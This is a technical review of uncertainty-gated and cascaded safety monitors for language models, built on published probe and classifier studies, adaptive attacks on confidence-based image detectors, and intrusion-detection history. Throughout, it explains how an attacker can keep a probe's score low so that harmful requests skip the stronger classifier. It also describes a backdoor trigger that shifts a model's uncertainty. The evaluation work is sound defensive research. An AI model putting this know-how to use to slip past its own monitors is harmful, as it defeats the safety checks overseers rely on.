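The entropy uses natural logarithms, so the first factor is zero when the guide is evenly split. Rarity runs from 0 for the most common words to 1 for the rarest. If the guide is 95% sure and the token has a rarity of 0.8, the score is about 0.40. If the guide is 55% sure about the same token, the score falls to 0.004. If it is 95% sure about a common word with a rarity of 0.05, the score is about 0.025. The guide acts if the score reaches a set fraction or multiple of the average over the last ten tokens.

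TUSA is therefore inactive when the guide's confidence is low or the word is common. However, its threshold adapts to recent scores. If an unfamiliar request lowered the guide's confidence on every token, the threshold would soon fall too, and the guide would still act on some tokens, with decisions little better than guesses.

Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with MARA, which uses the same guide on every token, so their results show what the gate changes. They tested five models on three sets of safety prompts and subtracted how often TUSA's answers were worse than MARA's from how often they were better. On average across the 15 comparisons, TUSA was ahead by 11.6 percentage points on helpfulness but behind by 2.1 points on harmlessness. It was less harmless than MARA in nine of the 15 comparisons, including eight of the nine with Mistral models. The researchers report an improvement on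 safety benchmarks using a score that combines helpfulness and harmlessness, and most of that improvement comes from more helpful answers.

The TUSA study also included a control that the SafeRemind study lacks, in which the guide acted on the same share of tokens, chosen at random. TUSA's combined score was on average between 6.0 and 12.2 points higher than with random selection, which suggests that the timing set by its gate is better than chance.

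Neither CoGATE nor TUSA has been tested against an attacker who tries to make the guide unsure. CoGATE's tests used ordinary programming tasks, and TUSA's safety tests used harmful requests without jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their small guide may not recognize subtle attacks.

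## Production monitoring that refers only unsure cases to a stronger classifier

SafeThinker's tests used small open models and fairly small sets of attacks. Google DeepMind has tested an uncertainty gate on data much closer to a public service's traffic, and Anthropic has tried a related cascade on a month of real traffic. Both companies report low costs and few false alarms. It is harder to find out how many attacks their first stages let through with high confidence.

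### The Gemini probe cascade

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The cascade starts with a probe that reads activations from a middle layer of Gemini. The probe calculates a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a short harmful passage still stands out in a very long prompt. The probe decides alone unless its score falls between two thresholds, in which case a language model decides.

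To compare systems, the researchers combined the error rates from nine test sets into one weighted average. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier on every prompt. A cascade that referred about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either. An appendix gives that share as about 3% for what seems to be the same setting.

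The cascade can beat Flash alone because Flash also makes mistakes. When the probe's score was very high or very low, using the probe's decision led to less weighted error than using Flash's. Beyond the best setting, referring more cases increased the weighted error.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the cost. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from referrals. If the referred prompts are of average length, a cost of 1/50 means referring about 2% of cases. Referring 8% would cost about 1/12 as much as Flash alone, so the two results probably come from different threshold settings.

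The improvement in accuracy is much less certain than the saving, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers advise caution about which system is best. They also found the best referral rate by comparing results on the test data, which favors the cascade a little. They argue that this isn't a serious problem because they varied only one parameter.

### What happens below the lower threshold

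In this system, a confident miss is an attack that scores at or below the lower threshold and gets a harmful answer from Gemini. The closest published figures are the false negative rates of the probe and of Flash when each works alone:

| Type of attack | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
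| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Prompts rewritten as narratives | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe missed far fewer existing jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed about twice as many of the narrative prompts. A developer who tested only on existing jailbreaks might conclude that the probe's low scores are safe to trust.

These figures don't measure how often the cascade fails, because some attacks that the probe misses when used alone, with its single threshold, would score high enough in the cascade to go to Flash. Kramár and colleagues don't report how many attacks scored below the lower threshold, or how many attacks of each type the cascade missed. Their introduction says the cascade had a lower false negative rate than the language model alone, but the plot they cite shows weighted error, which also includes false alarms.

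The missing number could matter a lot for the narrative prompts. Of the 431, the probe missed 183 and Flash missed 89. Flash therefore caught at least 94 prompts that the probe missed, more than a fifth of the total, even if the probe also missed all 89 that Flash did. The cascade catches these only if they score above the lower threshold, so it could catch all 94 or none of them, depending on where that threshold is.

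The method for choosing the thresholds doesn't limit this loss. It starts by sending every request to Flash and then considers letting the probe pass the k lowest-scoring requests instead. The change in error is

L(k) = sum over these k requests of (loss if the request passes − loss if Flash decides)

Passing an attack that Flash would have caught raises L, while passing a harmless request that Flash would have flagged lowers it. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. If the test sets are the same size, the method would let through nine attacks that Flash would have caught to avoid one of Flash's false alarms. This can be sensible for a service where attacks are rare, but total error can be low even with many confident misses.

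To calculate L, the researchers need to know which attacks fall below each possible lower threshold and whether Flash would have caught them, so they could probably publish the number of such attacks without new experiments.

The choice of weights has a large effect on error rates. In an earlier version of the study, where missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, a probe of the same design missed 69.61% of the narrative prompts, although its false alarm rate on short ordinary prompts was 0.21% rather than 0.7%. The researchers changed the weights because the false negative rates were so high.

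An attacker who tried to lower the probe's score could do better than these narrative prompts. The researchers had an AI model rewrite each request once, without telling it how the monitor had responded. They state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

They also considered choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds to give operators more control over the tradeoff between compute and error. But a single fixed pair gives the lowest error, and an attacker could resubmit a request until a random rule let it through. The resubmission problem doesn't apply to random checks on requests that have already passed, because those checks can only add scrutiny.

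### What Google tested and what it deployed

The experiments used fixed datasets and covered only prompts, not Gemini's answers. Kramár and colleagues write that the findings "have informed the successful deployment" of probes against misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They don't say that Google deployed the cascade or that the deployed probes use the experiments' thresholds.

This is good evidence that Google considers probes practical for a large service. It doesn't show how an uncertainty gate performs in production, because the deployed probes might trigger a different response or send high-scoring requests for review.

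### Which cases should go to the second stage?

In an earlier study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also sent uncertain cases to a language model. They wanted to identify conversations that might lead to significant harm, including misuse but also ordinary requests for medical or investment advice. Their probe reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

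The cascade ranks all conversations by their probe score, refers those closest to the median to a language model, and averages the language model's score with the probe's. It uses the median because the probe tended to underestimate the stakes, so a score of 0.5 was not necessarily where the probe was least certain.

When the second stage was a trained model with 8 billion parameters, a cascade that referred 40% of conversations to it had about the same AUROC as using that model on every conversation. When the second stage was the strongest language model tested, the cascade came close to that model's performance with much less compute, but didn't exceed it.

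McKenzie and colleagues also tried referring the conversations with the highest or lowest scores. Referring the middle ones and averaging the scores worked most consistently, but they would not recommend selecting conversations this way in a deployed system. They write that, in practice, the purpose of identifying a high-stakes conversation would be to flag it for further processing.

The rule may also fail on real traffic. Half of the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, so the median score was probably close to the boundary between the two classes. Suppose instead that one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and that the probe does well and ranks all the harmful ones in the top 5%. If the system refers the middle 10% of conversations, the language model will receive only harmless ones, so the probe will decide every harmful case alone.

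The probe can also be wrong without a sophisticated attack. The researchers wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand and found that superficial changes in wording could make the probe give a high-stakes request a low score.

Anthropic's cascade escalates suspicious exchanges rather than uncertain ones. In the final version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scores each exchange using Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic in a December 2025 trial.

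For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two classifiers' raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A raw score can be any number, and higher values indicate more harm. The formula lets the probe affect the result even after it has escalated an exchange. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0, and the classifier gives an exchange a score of 3. If the probe's score is −2, the final score is 0.25 and the system refuses. If an attacker lowers the probe's score to −3, the final score is −0.30 and the system allows the answer, even though the classifier's score is still 3. If the attacker lowers the probe's score further, below the escalation threshold, the classifier doesn't run.

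Cunningham and colleagues tested this system against people who could adapt their attacks, which makes their evidence stronger than results from a fixed set of prompts. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an undefended model's.

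Testers found five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage version of the system, which used a small language model as its first stage. The new system's rate is lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the new system were as vulnerable as the earlier one, testers would find an average of about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about half the time.

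Who makes the attempts also matters more than how many there are. None of the paid testers found a single attack that got the earlier version to answer all eight questions in detail. Expert testers outside that program later found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a subject), but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The same study allows a rough comparison between a gated and an ungated classifier. Testers found 0.00885 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts when one classifier read every exchange, and 0.00878 with the earlier two-stage system. Gating therefore did not visibly weaken security, much as gating LLaMA Guard by entropy made it miss only a few more attacks. But these rates are based on two and five vulnerabilities, and the two-stage system used newer classifiers and faced different questions.

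The two companies also set the threshold below which a case passes differently. For the earlier version, Anthropic aimed to flag nearly all known attacks, while Google's researchers minimized an error measure that counts false alarms heavily. An operator could also use Anthropic's approach in an uncertainty cascade, first choosing a lower threshold that catches enough attacks and then setting the upper one to control false alarms.

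### A probe that reads every token

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, published in November 2026, describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The company wanted a probe accurate enough to work without a second stage. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates its score at every token. It keeps a running memory of the conversation, so a score can depend on earlier messages.

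Reflection AI trained the probe on about a million labeled passages from long sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. Labeling each passage separately teaches the probe to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply, such as a refusal. The researchers compared it with Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text of each passage and what came before it. They set the thresholds for both so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set would trigger an alarm:

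| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions with harmful content detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe was much better at finding harmful passages, but only slightly better at recognizing that a session contained one. Finding the passage is still useful because it lets a monitor interrupt the agent at the right moment. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false alarm rates. The researchers also used a more elaborate language-model process to create the labels, so the probe's success doesn't mean that language models are worse at judging harm when they have more time.

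With 64 simultaneous users, monitoring slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6% when the probe ran on an extra graphics processor. However, this used five processors instead of four, so output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the original four processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The shared setup is therefore the better indication of how much the probe slows Beam when processors are scarce.

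On recorded attacks that had already got past Beam's other safeguards, the probe reduced the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behavior the attacks covered, at least one successful attempt went undetected.

### What cheap monitoring does to the cost argument

Running a probe only on unsure cases would save little computation. Cunningham and colleagues describe the computation a probe adds as effectively zero. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

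Running a probe on every token makes the attacker's task harder, because a single high score during a long answer can raise an alarm, but confident misses can still happen.

A cheap first stage also lets an operator send many more cases to the second stage. Suppose that running Anthropic's second classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit. In the earlier two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much and read everything, while the second read about 10% of traffic:

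1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

The probe uses almost no compute, so escalating 5.5% of traffic brings the total to about 0.055 times the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on all traffic. That is roughly an eighth of what the earlier system used, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. With the earlier system's compute, Anthropic could instead have used the probe and escalated about 43% of traffic.

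Removing the gate and running the second-stage classifier on every exchange may even be affordable. The newer second-stage classifier cost a third as much to run as its predecessor. By the researchers' figures, using it this way would cost about half as much as their last-generation system, which had separate classifiers for prompts and answers.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to let a probe pass nearly everything without a second check. Other reasons for a gate are that a language model takes time to respond and raises its own false alarms. Those false alarms are why referring more cases eventually increased the total error in Google's experiments. An operator could limit them by requiring a higher score from the second stage, or by using it to review conversations afterward instead of blocking answers. The savings could also pay for random checks of the traffic that the probe passes.

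### Why robust classifiers can form a fragile cascade

Testing each classifier separately is not enough, because an attacker may be able to influence which one makes the decision. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, using image classifiers that can sometimes *certify* an answer. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the image below a certain size will change that classifier's answer.

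In their cascade, the classifiers examine an image in a fixed order, and the first one that can certify its answer decides. If none can, the last one decides. Earlier researchers had assumed that a certificate from any one classifier also applied to the whole cascade. This is false, as an example with two classifiers shows:

1. Classifier A can't certify its answer for an image of a handwritten digit, so the image goes to classifier B. B certifies that the digit is a 3, and the cascade answers 3.
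2. An attacker makes a small change to the image.
3. A can now certify its answer, which is 8. The cascade answers 8 and never consults B.

Both certificates are correct. B would still have answered 3 after the change, as its certificate guaranteed. A would have answered 8 for both images, but could certify that answer only for the changed one. The attacker only needed to change which classifier's answer the cascade used.

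Mangal and colleagues found such changes for up to 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. In one test on handwritten digits, the cascade's reported robust accuracy was 96%, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. The best single classifier in that cascade had a valid guarantee for 95.5% of the images. In seven of eight tests on handwritten digits, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the accuracy guaranteed for its best single classifier.

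The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, where the attack succeeded on 3% to 18% of the certified images. The cascades' accuracy under attack stayed above the best single classifier's guaranteed accuracy, although a stronger attack might have reduced it further. The severity of the problem therefore depends on the classifiers and the data.

One way to keep the guarantee is to have every classifier vote on every image. The combined answer is certified only if its certified votes outnumber the certified votes for any other answer plus all the uncertified votes. This works because a small change to the image could, at worst, move every uncertified vote to the runner-up, but it cannot move any certified vote. However, every classifier then has to run on every image, so the cascade no longer saves computation.

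Language-model monitors don't provide certificates, and a jailbreak can change far more than a few pixels, so these percentages don't apply to them. But an uncertainty cascade has the same weakness, so developers need to test the complete system against attackers who know how it decides which cases to refer to the stronger classifier.

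## Adaptive tests of confidence-based detectors

Since 2017, image-classification researchers have tested whether an attacker can keep an uncertainty score low. They study *adversarial examples*, images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Several early detectors of these images rejected an image when the classifier seemed unsure of its label. Such a detector is an uncertainty gate whose second stage is a refusal, so these experiments are the most direct evidence of how well gates withstand an informed attacker. Almost none of the experiments involve language models, however.

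### Lowering uncertainty and raising it

Ledda and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack on uncertainty estimates. An *overconfidence attack* lowers the measured uncertainty, so that people or other software trust an answer they should have questioned. An *underconfidence attack* raises it, so that they distrust good answers. Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks. Against a gate, an overconfidence attack gets harmful requests through because the model appears confident. An underconfidence attack sends harmless requests to the second stage, which adds work and can lead to delays or refusals for ordinary users.

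One of the earliest detectors, from 2017, ran the classifier many times on each image, with different random parts of the network switched off each time (dropout), and measured how much the predictions varied. According to Ledda and colleagues, it rejected 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and only 1% of ordinary ones. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that also reduced this variation. It got past the detector 98% of the time, but it needed notably large changes to the images.

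A classifier's uncertainty first rises and then falls as an attacker alters an image to change its label. The attacker has to move the image across the boundary between two classes, where the classifier is least sure. If the attacker stops as soon as the label changes, the image stays near the boundary and an uncertainty detector will probably catch it. Moving further into the wrong class lowers the uncertainty but takes a larger change to the image. The entropy of a language model's choice between refusing and complying rises and falls in the same way.

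The attacker's task is easier when the label doesn't have to change. Ledda and colleagues made models less uncertain about images without trying to cause errors, and all the uncertainty-estimation methods they tested were vulnerable. The least robust was the *deep ensemble*, which trains several networks separately and measures how much they disagree. With the largest image change they allowed, the variance of a five-network ensemble fell to about 0.000001, compared with 0.0001 for a network trained with dropout, from similar starting levels. The classifier's accuracy didn't fall, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

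They also mixed 600 images of kinds familiar to the classifier with 900 of kinds it had never seen. Without an attack, the unfamiliar images had higher uncertainty. When the researchers altered the unfamiliar images enough, those images had lower uncertainty than the familiar ones, so a system that rejected the most uncertain images would have rejected the familiar ones first.

An attacker is in this easier position when the language model already complies with the harmful request, for example after a long prefill. The attacker then only needs to keep the detector's score low.

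### Ordinary attacks can look confident too

An attacker may not need to aim for low uncertainty. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested 14 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using the probability of the most likely class as the measure of confidence. On ordinary images, confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.920. When the task was to separate ordinary images from attacked ones, the AUROC fell to 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023 as the researchers allowed larger changes to the images.

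An AUROC of 0.023 means that when an attacked image was paired at random with an ordinary one, the classifier was more confident about the attacked image about 98% of the time. The attack kept pushing the image toward the wrong class after the label had changed, although it was not designed to evade a detector. A rule that rejected unsure classifications would have rejected mostly ordinary images.

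An operator could instead reject unusually confident classifications. This would work well against that attack, but an image just past the decision boundary would get through.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes confidence-based detection as an early approach with limited effectiveness, because adaptive attacks can keep confidence high. Its detector uses entropy as only one of five measures of how a classifier responds to small changes in an image. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.921 on a mixture of attack types, but the paper lists adaptive attacks as a remaining risk.

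### Defenders' tests of their own detectors

Some defenders report that their detectors lose little accuracy against adaptive attacks. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis, 2019) describes a detector that also switches off random units and measures the variance of the outputs. For each image, it chooses the units to make the variance as low as possible. This is meant to lower the variance more for ordinary images than for adversarial ones, which would widen the gap between them.

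They then tested an attacker who tried to cause an error and lower the variance at the same time. The table shows AUROC on photographs of cats and dogs for several versions of the detector and two earlier methods:

| Method | Ordinary single-step attack | As the attacker put more weight on low variance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance minimization, exact | 0.735 | Fell slightly |
| Variance minimization, linear approximation | 0.708 | Fell slightly |
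| Variance minimization, updated at each layer | 0.761 | Gave the best results overall |
| Uniform dropout | 0.701 | Rose slightly |
| Activation pruning | 0.703 | Rose slightly |

The attack also fooled the classifier less often when it had to lower the variance. This is limited evidence of robustness because the researchers built their adaptive attack on the weakest attack in their study. The ordinary version of that attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 74.9%, while a stronger attack that worked in repeated small steps reduced it to 12.9%. The weaker attack takes a single step, which may not move an image far enough past the decision boundary for its uncertainty to fall again. The detectors were also inaccurate to begin with. At an AUROC of 0.735, an ordinary image looks more suspicious than an attacked one in over a quarter of random pairs.

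*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that attacks each incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label. An image that an attacker has moved just across the boundary between two labels takes few steps to move back, so a low count suggests tampering. To evade the detector, an attacker has to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

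This worked but required larger changes. On handwritten digits, raising the confidence of the adversarial images increased the count from about 1 to 43 and the size of the change by about half. On CIFAR-10, a similar increase more than doubled the size of the change. At the highest confidence Zhao and colleagues tested, about 3% of the adversarial digits passed the detector. They then added a second detector that flags large changes. On its own, it missed about 21% of the least confident attacks and none of the most confident ones, and no attack passed both detectors.

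The attacker in this test varied only the confidence and didn't try to evade the second detector. Zhao and colleagues also considered an attack that would raise the step count directly, but dismissed it as infeasible because it would need too much computation. The result is good evidence that the two detectors cover each other's weaknesses against this attack, but it doesn't show that an attacker who targeted both would fail.

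### When attack success falls but evasion rises

An adaptive attack often fools the classifier less often than an ordinary one. Defenders sometimes count this as a success for the detector, but what matters is how often the attack both works and goes undetected:

evasion rate = P(attack fools the classifier) × P(detector misses it | attack fools the classifier)

*DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) runs the classifier normally, then again with some of its weights randomly removed, and treats a large difference between the outputs as a sign of an attack. It removes more weights when the classifier is more confident, so it adds the most noise in the cases that an uncertainty gate would ignore. It varies the noise because detectors that used a fixed amount failed against confident attacks. Increasing the fixed amount caught those attacks but also flagged about 80% of ordinary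 images.

DNNShield detected an average of 86% of ordinary attacks on one classifier and 88% on another, with false alarms on 6% of harmless images. In one test with a high-confidence attack, it detected 93%, while an earlier method called feature squeezing detected 4%.

Samavatian and colleagues then tested attacks designed to make the classifier respond as it does to a harmless image, a form of what security researchers call mimicry. The first three columns of numbers below are their results for the classifier ResNet-50, and the last is the product of the success rate and the miss rate:

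| Emphasis on imitation | Size of change | Fooled the classifier | Detected, of those | Fooled the classifier undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.7 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Low | 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| High | 8.5 | 100% | 84% | 16% |
| Highest | 47.0 | 31% | 39% | 19% |

The researchers conclude that the defense is robust, partly because the last attack succeeded less often and left visible marks on the images. But that attack also had the highest evasion rate of the four, and the third attack did almost as well with less than a fifth of the distortion. On the other classifier, VGG16, the evasion rate rose from 1% to 5%, then 11%. These rates are far below 100%, so the defense remains useful, but they rose as the attacker took more account of it.

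Kalita and Singh ran a similar test on a detector that checks whether a label survives small changes such as blurring or a slight rotation. When the attacker ignored the detector, 98% of attacks changed the label and the detector's AUROC was 0.81. When the attacker put moderate weight on keeping the label stable, 70% succeeded and the AUROC fell to 0.67. With a heavy weight, only 6% succeeded and the AUROC fell to 0.09.

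In the last figure, 94% of the images were failed attacks that the classifier still labeled correctly, so the detector's apparent complete failure is little evidence of how it handles successful attacks. The moderate weight may be the best choice for an attacker, because most attacks still worked and the detector had become much less accurate. The study doesn't report how many of those successful attacks would have passed the detector at a given threshold. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can rarely fool the model while staying stable, but note that they didn't test stronger adaptive attacks.

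### When a confident attack is easier to detect

High confidence can also make an attack easier to detect. The detector in *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) compares activations from the later layers of a classifier with patterns from ordinary and adversarial images. Images that the classifier confidently mislabeled tended to have more abnormal activations and were easier to detect than images that only just crossed the decision boundary.

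This is compatible with the finding that confident images get past uncertainty detectors, because the two kinds of detectors use different signals. Moving an image deeper into the wrong class makes the classifier's output look normal, but it can make the activations or the image itself look unusual.

Lu and colleagues used this tradeoff by adding a second rule that rejects an image if the classifier is unsure. They tested it against attacks that targeted both the classifier and the activation detector. In one such test on CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that got through fell from 18.7% with the activation detector alone to 7.3% with both. The attacks that evaded the detector had an average confidence of 69%, compared with 95% for ordinary images. The extra rule also rejected about 7% of ordinary images.

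The tradeoff doesn't hold for every detector. Lu and colleagues ran the same kind of attack against an older activation detector, and the resulting images had an average confidence of 97%. Adding the confidence rule to that detector reduced the share of attacks that got through only from 12.3% to 11.6%. With SafetyNet's own detector, the rule reduced the share for one attack on the larger ImageNet collection only from 25.2% to 23.2%. A second signal is useful only if evading the first makes the second harder to evade.

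The attacks in this study may also have been weak. SafetyNet's detector converts activations into a few discrete levels, which makes it hard for an attacker to tell which small changes would help. Zhao and colleagues note that later attacks got around such obstacles and easily bypassed most defenses that didn't retrain the classifier itself. A better attack might have evaded SafetyNet without lowering the classifier's confidence so much.

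Even where the tradeoff is real, an uncertainty gate can't benefit from it. SafetyNet checks every image with both rules and rejects any that either rule flags. A gate would run the activation detector only on images that the classifier was unsure about, so the detector would never run on the confident attacks, which it detects best.

Suppose an activation detector catches 95% of attacks where the model is confident and 60% of attacks where it is unsure, and that attacks are split evenly between the two. Running the detector on every input catches 77.5% of attacks. Running it only when the model is unsure catches 30%, and an attacker can reduce this to zero by using only attacks where the model is confident. If the operator instead rejects every input where the model is unsure and runs the detector on the rest, as SafetyNet does in effect, the detector still catches 95% of that attacker's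 attempts.

### Changing the model instead of the input

An attacker who can alter a language model may not need to search for special inputs. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, fine-tuned four open models so that a hidden trigger in the prompt changed their uncertainty about multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, not by what the model writes about its own confidence. They aimed to spread out these probabilities without changing the most likely option, so the model would still give the same answer.

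With about 2,000 training questions, the trigger raised uncertainty on every test question for three models and on 97.2% for the fourth. It usually worked on unfamiliar material too, although the rate for one model fell to 57.2% on medical questions. Any rise in uncertainty counted as a success, so these rates don't show how often uncertainty would have crossed a particular threshold.

The researchers made the model look less certain, which would trigger a safety mechanism unnecessarily rather than keep it from triggering when it should. Their training method pulls the model's probabilities toward a distribution the attacker chooses, so it could plausibly lower uncertainty too, but they didn't test this. The study also covered only multiple-choice questions, where the entropy of a single token measures the uncertainty of the whole answer.

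This threat mainly concerns operators who use a model someone else has fine-tuned. They can't assume that the model's entropy behaves as it did in published tests of the original. A separate classifier that takes only the text as input would not depend on the altered probabilities.

### What carries over to language models

If a language model's defense relies on a score that the attacker's input affects, the attacker can try to control the score along with the output, as in these tests. The percentages don't apply to language models, though, because their attackers face different constraints, some harder and some easier.

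Text is harder to adjust than images. An attacker can lower an image's uncertainty score gradually by changing its pixels by tiny amounts. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so replacing one word may change the score, the meaning and whether the model complies together. The attacker may also have to keep entropy low over hundreds of tokens of an answer, whereas an image classifier makes a single prediction.

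On the other hand, the size of the change to the input matters much less for language models. Several of the image defenses above look strong mainly because evading them distorts the picture, but a person who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions has no original prompt to stay close to and can rewrite the whole request. The closest equivalent to distortion is how much usefulness the answer loses when the attacker keeps entropy low. Any wrong label counts as a success against an image classifier, but a harmful answer has to be accurate and detailed enough to help the attacker.

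Most of the image studies assumed that the attacker could inspect both the classifier and the detector, but someone using a commercial chatbot usually can't see token probabilities or the gate's score. Hiding these values should slow evasion, but it is weak protection for a gate on an open model, because anyone can run the model and calculate its entropy. To keep the gate's decisions private, an operator also has to prevent response times from revealing when the second stage runs.

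Finally, an image attack has to pass through a region of high uncertainty because it has to make the classifier wrong. A jailbreak has to pass through a similar region only if the model would otherwise refuse. If safety training never taught the model to refuse a particular request, there may be no conflict between refusing and complying for the attacker to hide.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 language-model defenses adaptively, but none of the defenses appears to have used an uncertainty trigger. Their study therefore gives reason to distrust static test results for uncertainty-triggered defenses, but it does not measure how those defenses fail.

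No published study appears to test an entropy-triggered language-model defense against an attacker who tries to keep entropy low. The image studies suggest that an informative test would need to start from an attack that is already strong without the defense, then try several balances between getting the model to comply and keeping entropy low. It would also need to count the harmful answers that are useful to the attacker and don't trigger the defense. Reporting only a drop in attack success rate, or only a drop in the detector's AUROC, could hide the balance that works best for the attacker.

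## Historical evidence from intrusion detection

In the 1990s, security researchers built detectors that, like uncertainty gates, respond to unusual activity rather than harm itself. Other researchers later tested whether intruders could make their attacks look normal, so this field has a longer record of adaptive attacks than language-model defenses do.

### Learning what a program normally does

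An *anomaly detector* learns how a system normally behaves and raises an alarm when the behavior changes. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) applied this idea to *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. An intruder who takes over a program usually needs system calls to do lasting damage. Because the detector learns only from normal use, it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. In early tests, it detected several common intrusions through programs that handle email and printing.

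A later version called stide works as follows:

1. Run the program normally and record its system calls in order.
2. Slide a window of fixed length along the recording and store every sequence that appears in it.
3. Slide the same window along the program's calls during monitoring, and count each sequence that isn't in the store as a mismatch.
4. Add up the mismatches over a recent stretch, such as the last 20 sequences, to get a score.

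Suppose that a program has only two normal runs, with these invented calls:

- unlock, read, save, close (it unlocks a private file and saves a copy)
- greet, read, send, close (it contacts another computer and sends a public file)

An intruder then makes the program run unlock, read, send, close, which sends the private file to another computer.

| Window length | Sequences in the intruder's run | Result |
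|---|---|---|
| Two | unlock–read, read–send, send–close | All occurred in normal use |
| Three | unlock–read–send, read–send–close | unlock–read–send is new |

The detector needs a window of three to find a mismatch, because with a window of two it finds nothing wrong, although the run as a whole never occurred in normal use. If the normal runs and the intruder's run all had an extra call, check, after read, the detector would need a window of four to catch the theft.

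### What a short window can't detect

*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) reported that short sequences of system calls separated normal from abnormal behavior well. But the sequences had to be at least six calls long to reveal an anomaly in every attack recorded for the study, and nobody knew why.

*Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) gives the explanation. It defines a *minimal foreign sequence* as one that never occurs in the normal data, although every shorter sequence within it does. In the toy example, unlock–read–send is a minimal foreign sequence of length three. stide can detect such a sequence only if its window is at least as long as the sequence.

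They confirmed this by inserting minimal foreign sequences of lengths 2 to 9 into artificial data and trying window lengths from 2 to 15. stide detected the inserted sequence if and only if the window was at least as long as the sequence. When the window is too short, there are no mismatches, so adding them up over a longer stretch can't help.

Tan and Maxion then looked for minimal foreign sequences in recordings of real attacks on sendmail, an email program. The shortest sequence had a length of two in ten of the 11 recordings and six in the other. The famous window length of six therefore came from a single recording, and it might be too short for the next attack.

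They also tested a detector that estimates the probability of each event from the events just before it. It found every inserted sequence, even with a window of two, because the shorter parts of those sequences were rare in the normal data. Stide treats a rare sequence the same as a common one. This result favors probability-based scores such as perplexity, but the test didn't include anomalies whose parts were all common.

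Entropy was less useful. Other researchers had suggested that it might explain the sequence length of six, because the entropy of the next call, given the calls before it, dropped to almost zero at about that length. But Tan and Maxion got a very similar curve from random data. A long random sequence usually occurs only once in a sample, so whatever follows it looks perfectly predictable. Low entropy in a limited sample can therefore result from the amount of data collected.

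No one had shown that the attacks caused these anomalies, either. The six calls in the unusual recording were fork, connect, close, close, connect and open, none of which is suspicious by itself. Tan and Maxion acknowledge that this sequence may have counted as new only because the recording of normal use was too short.

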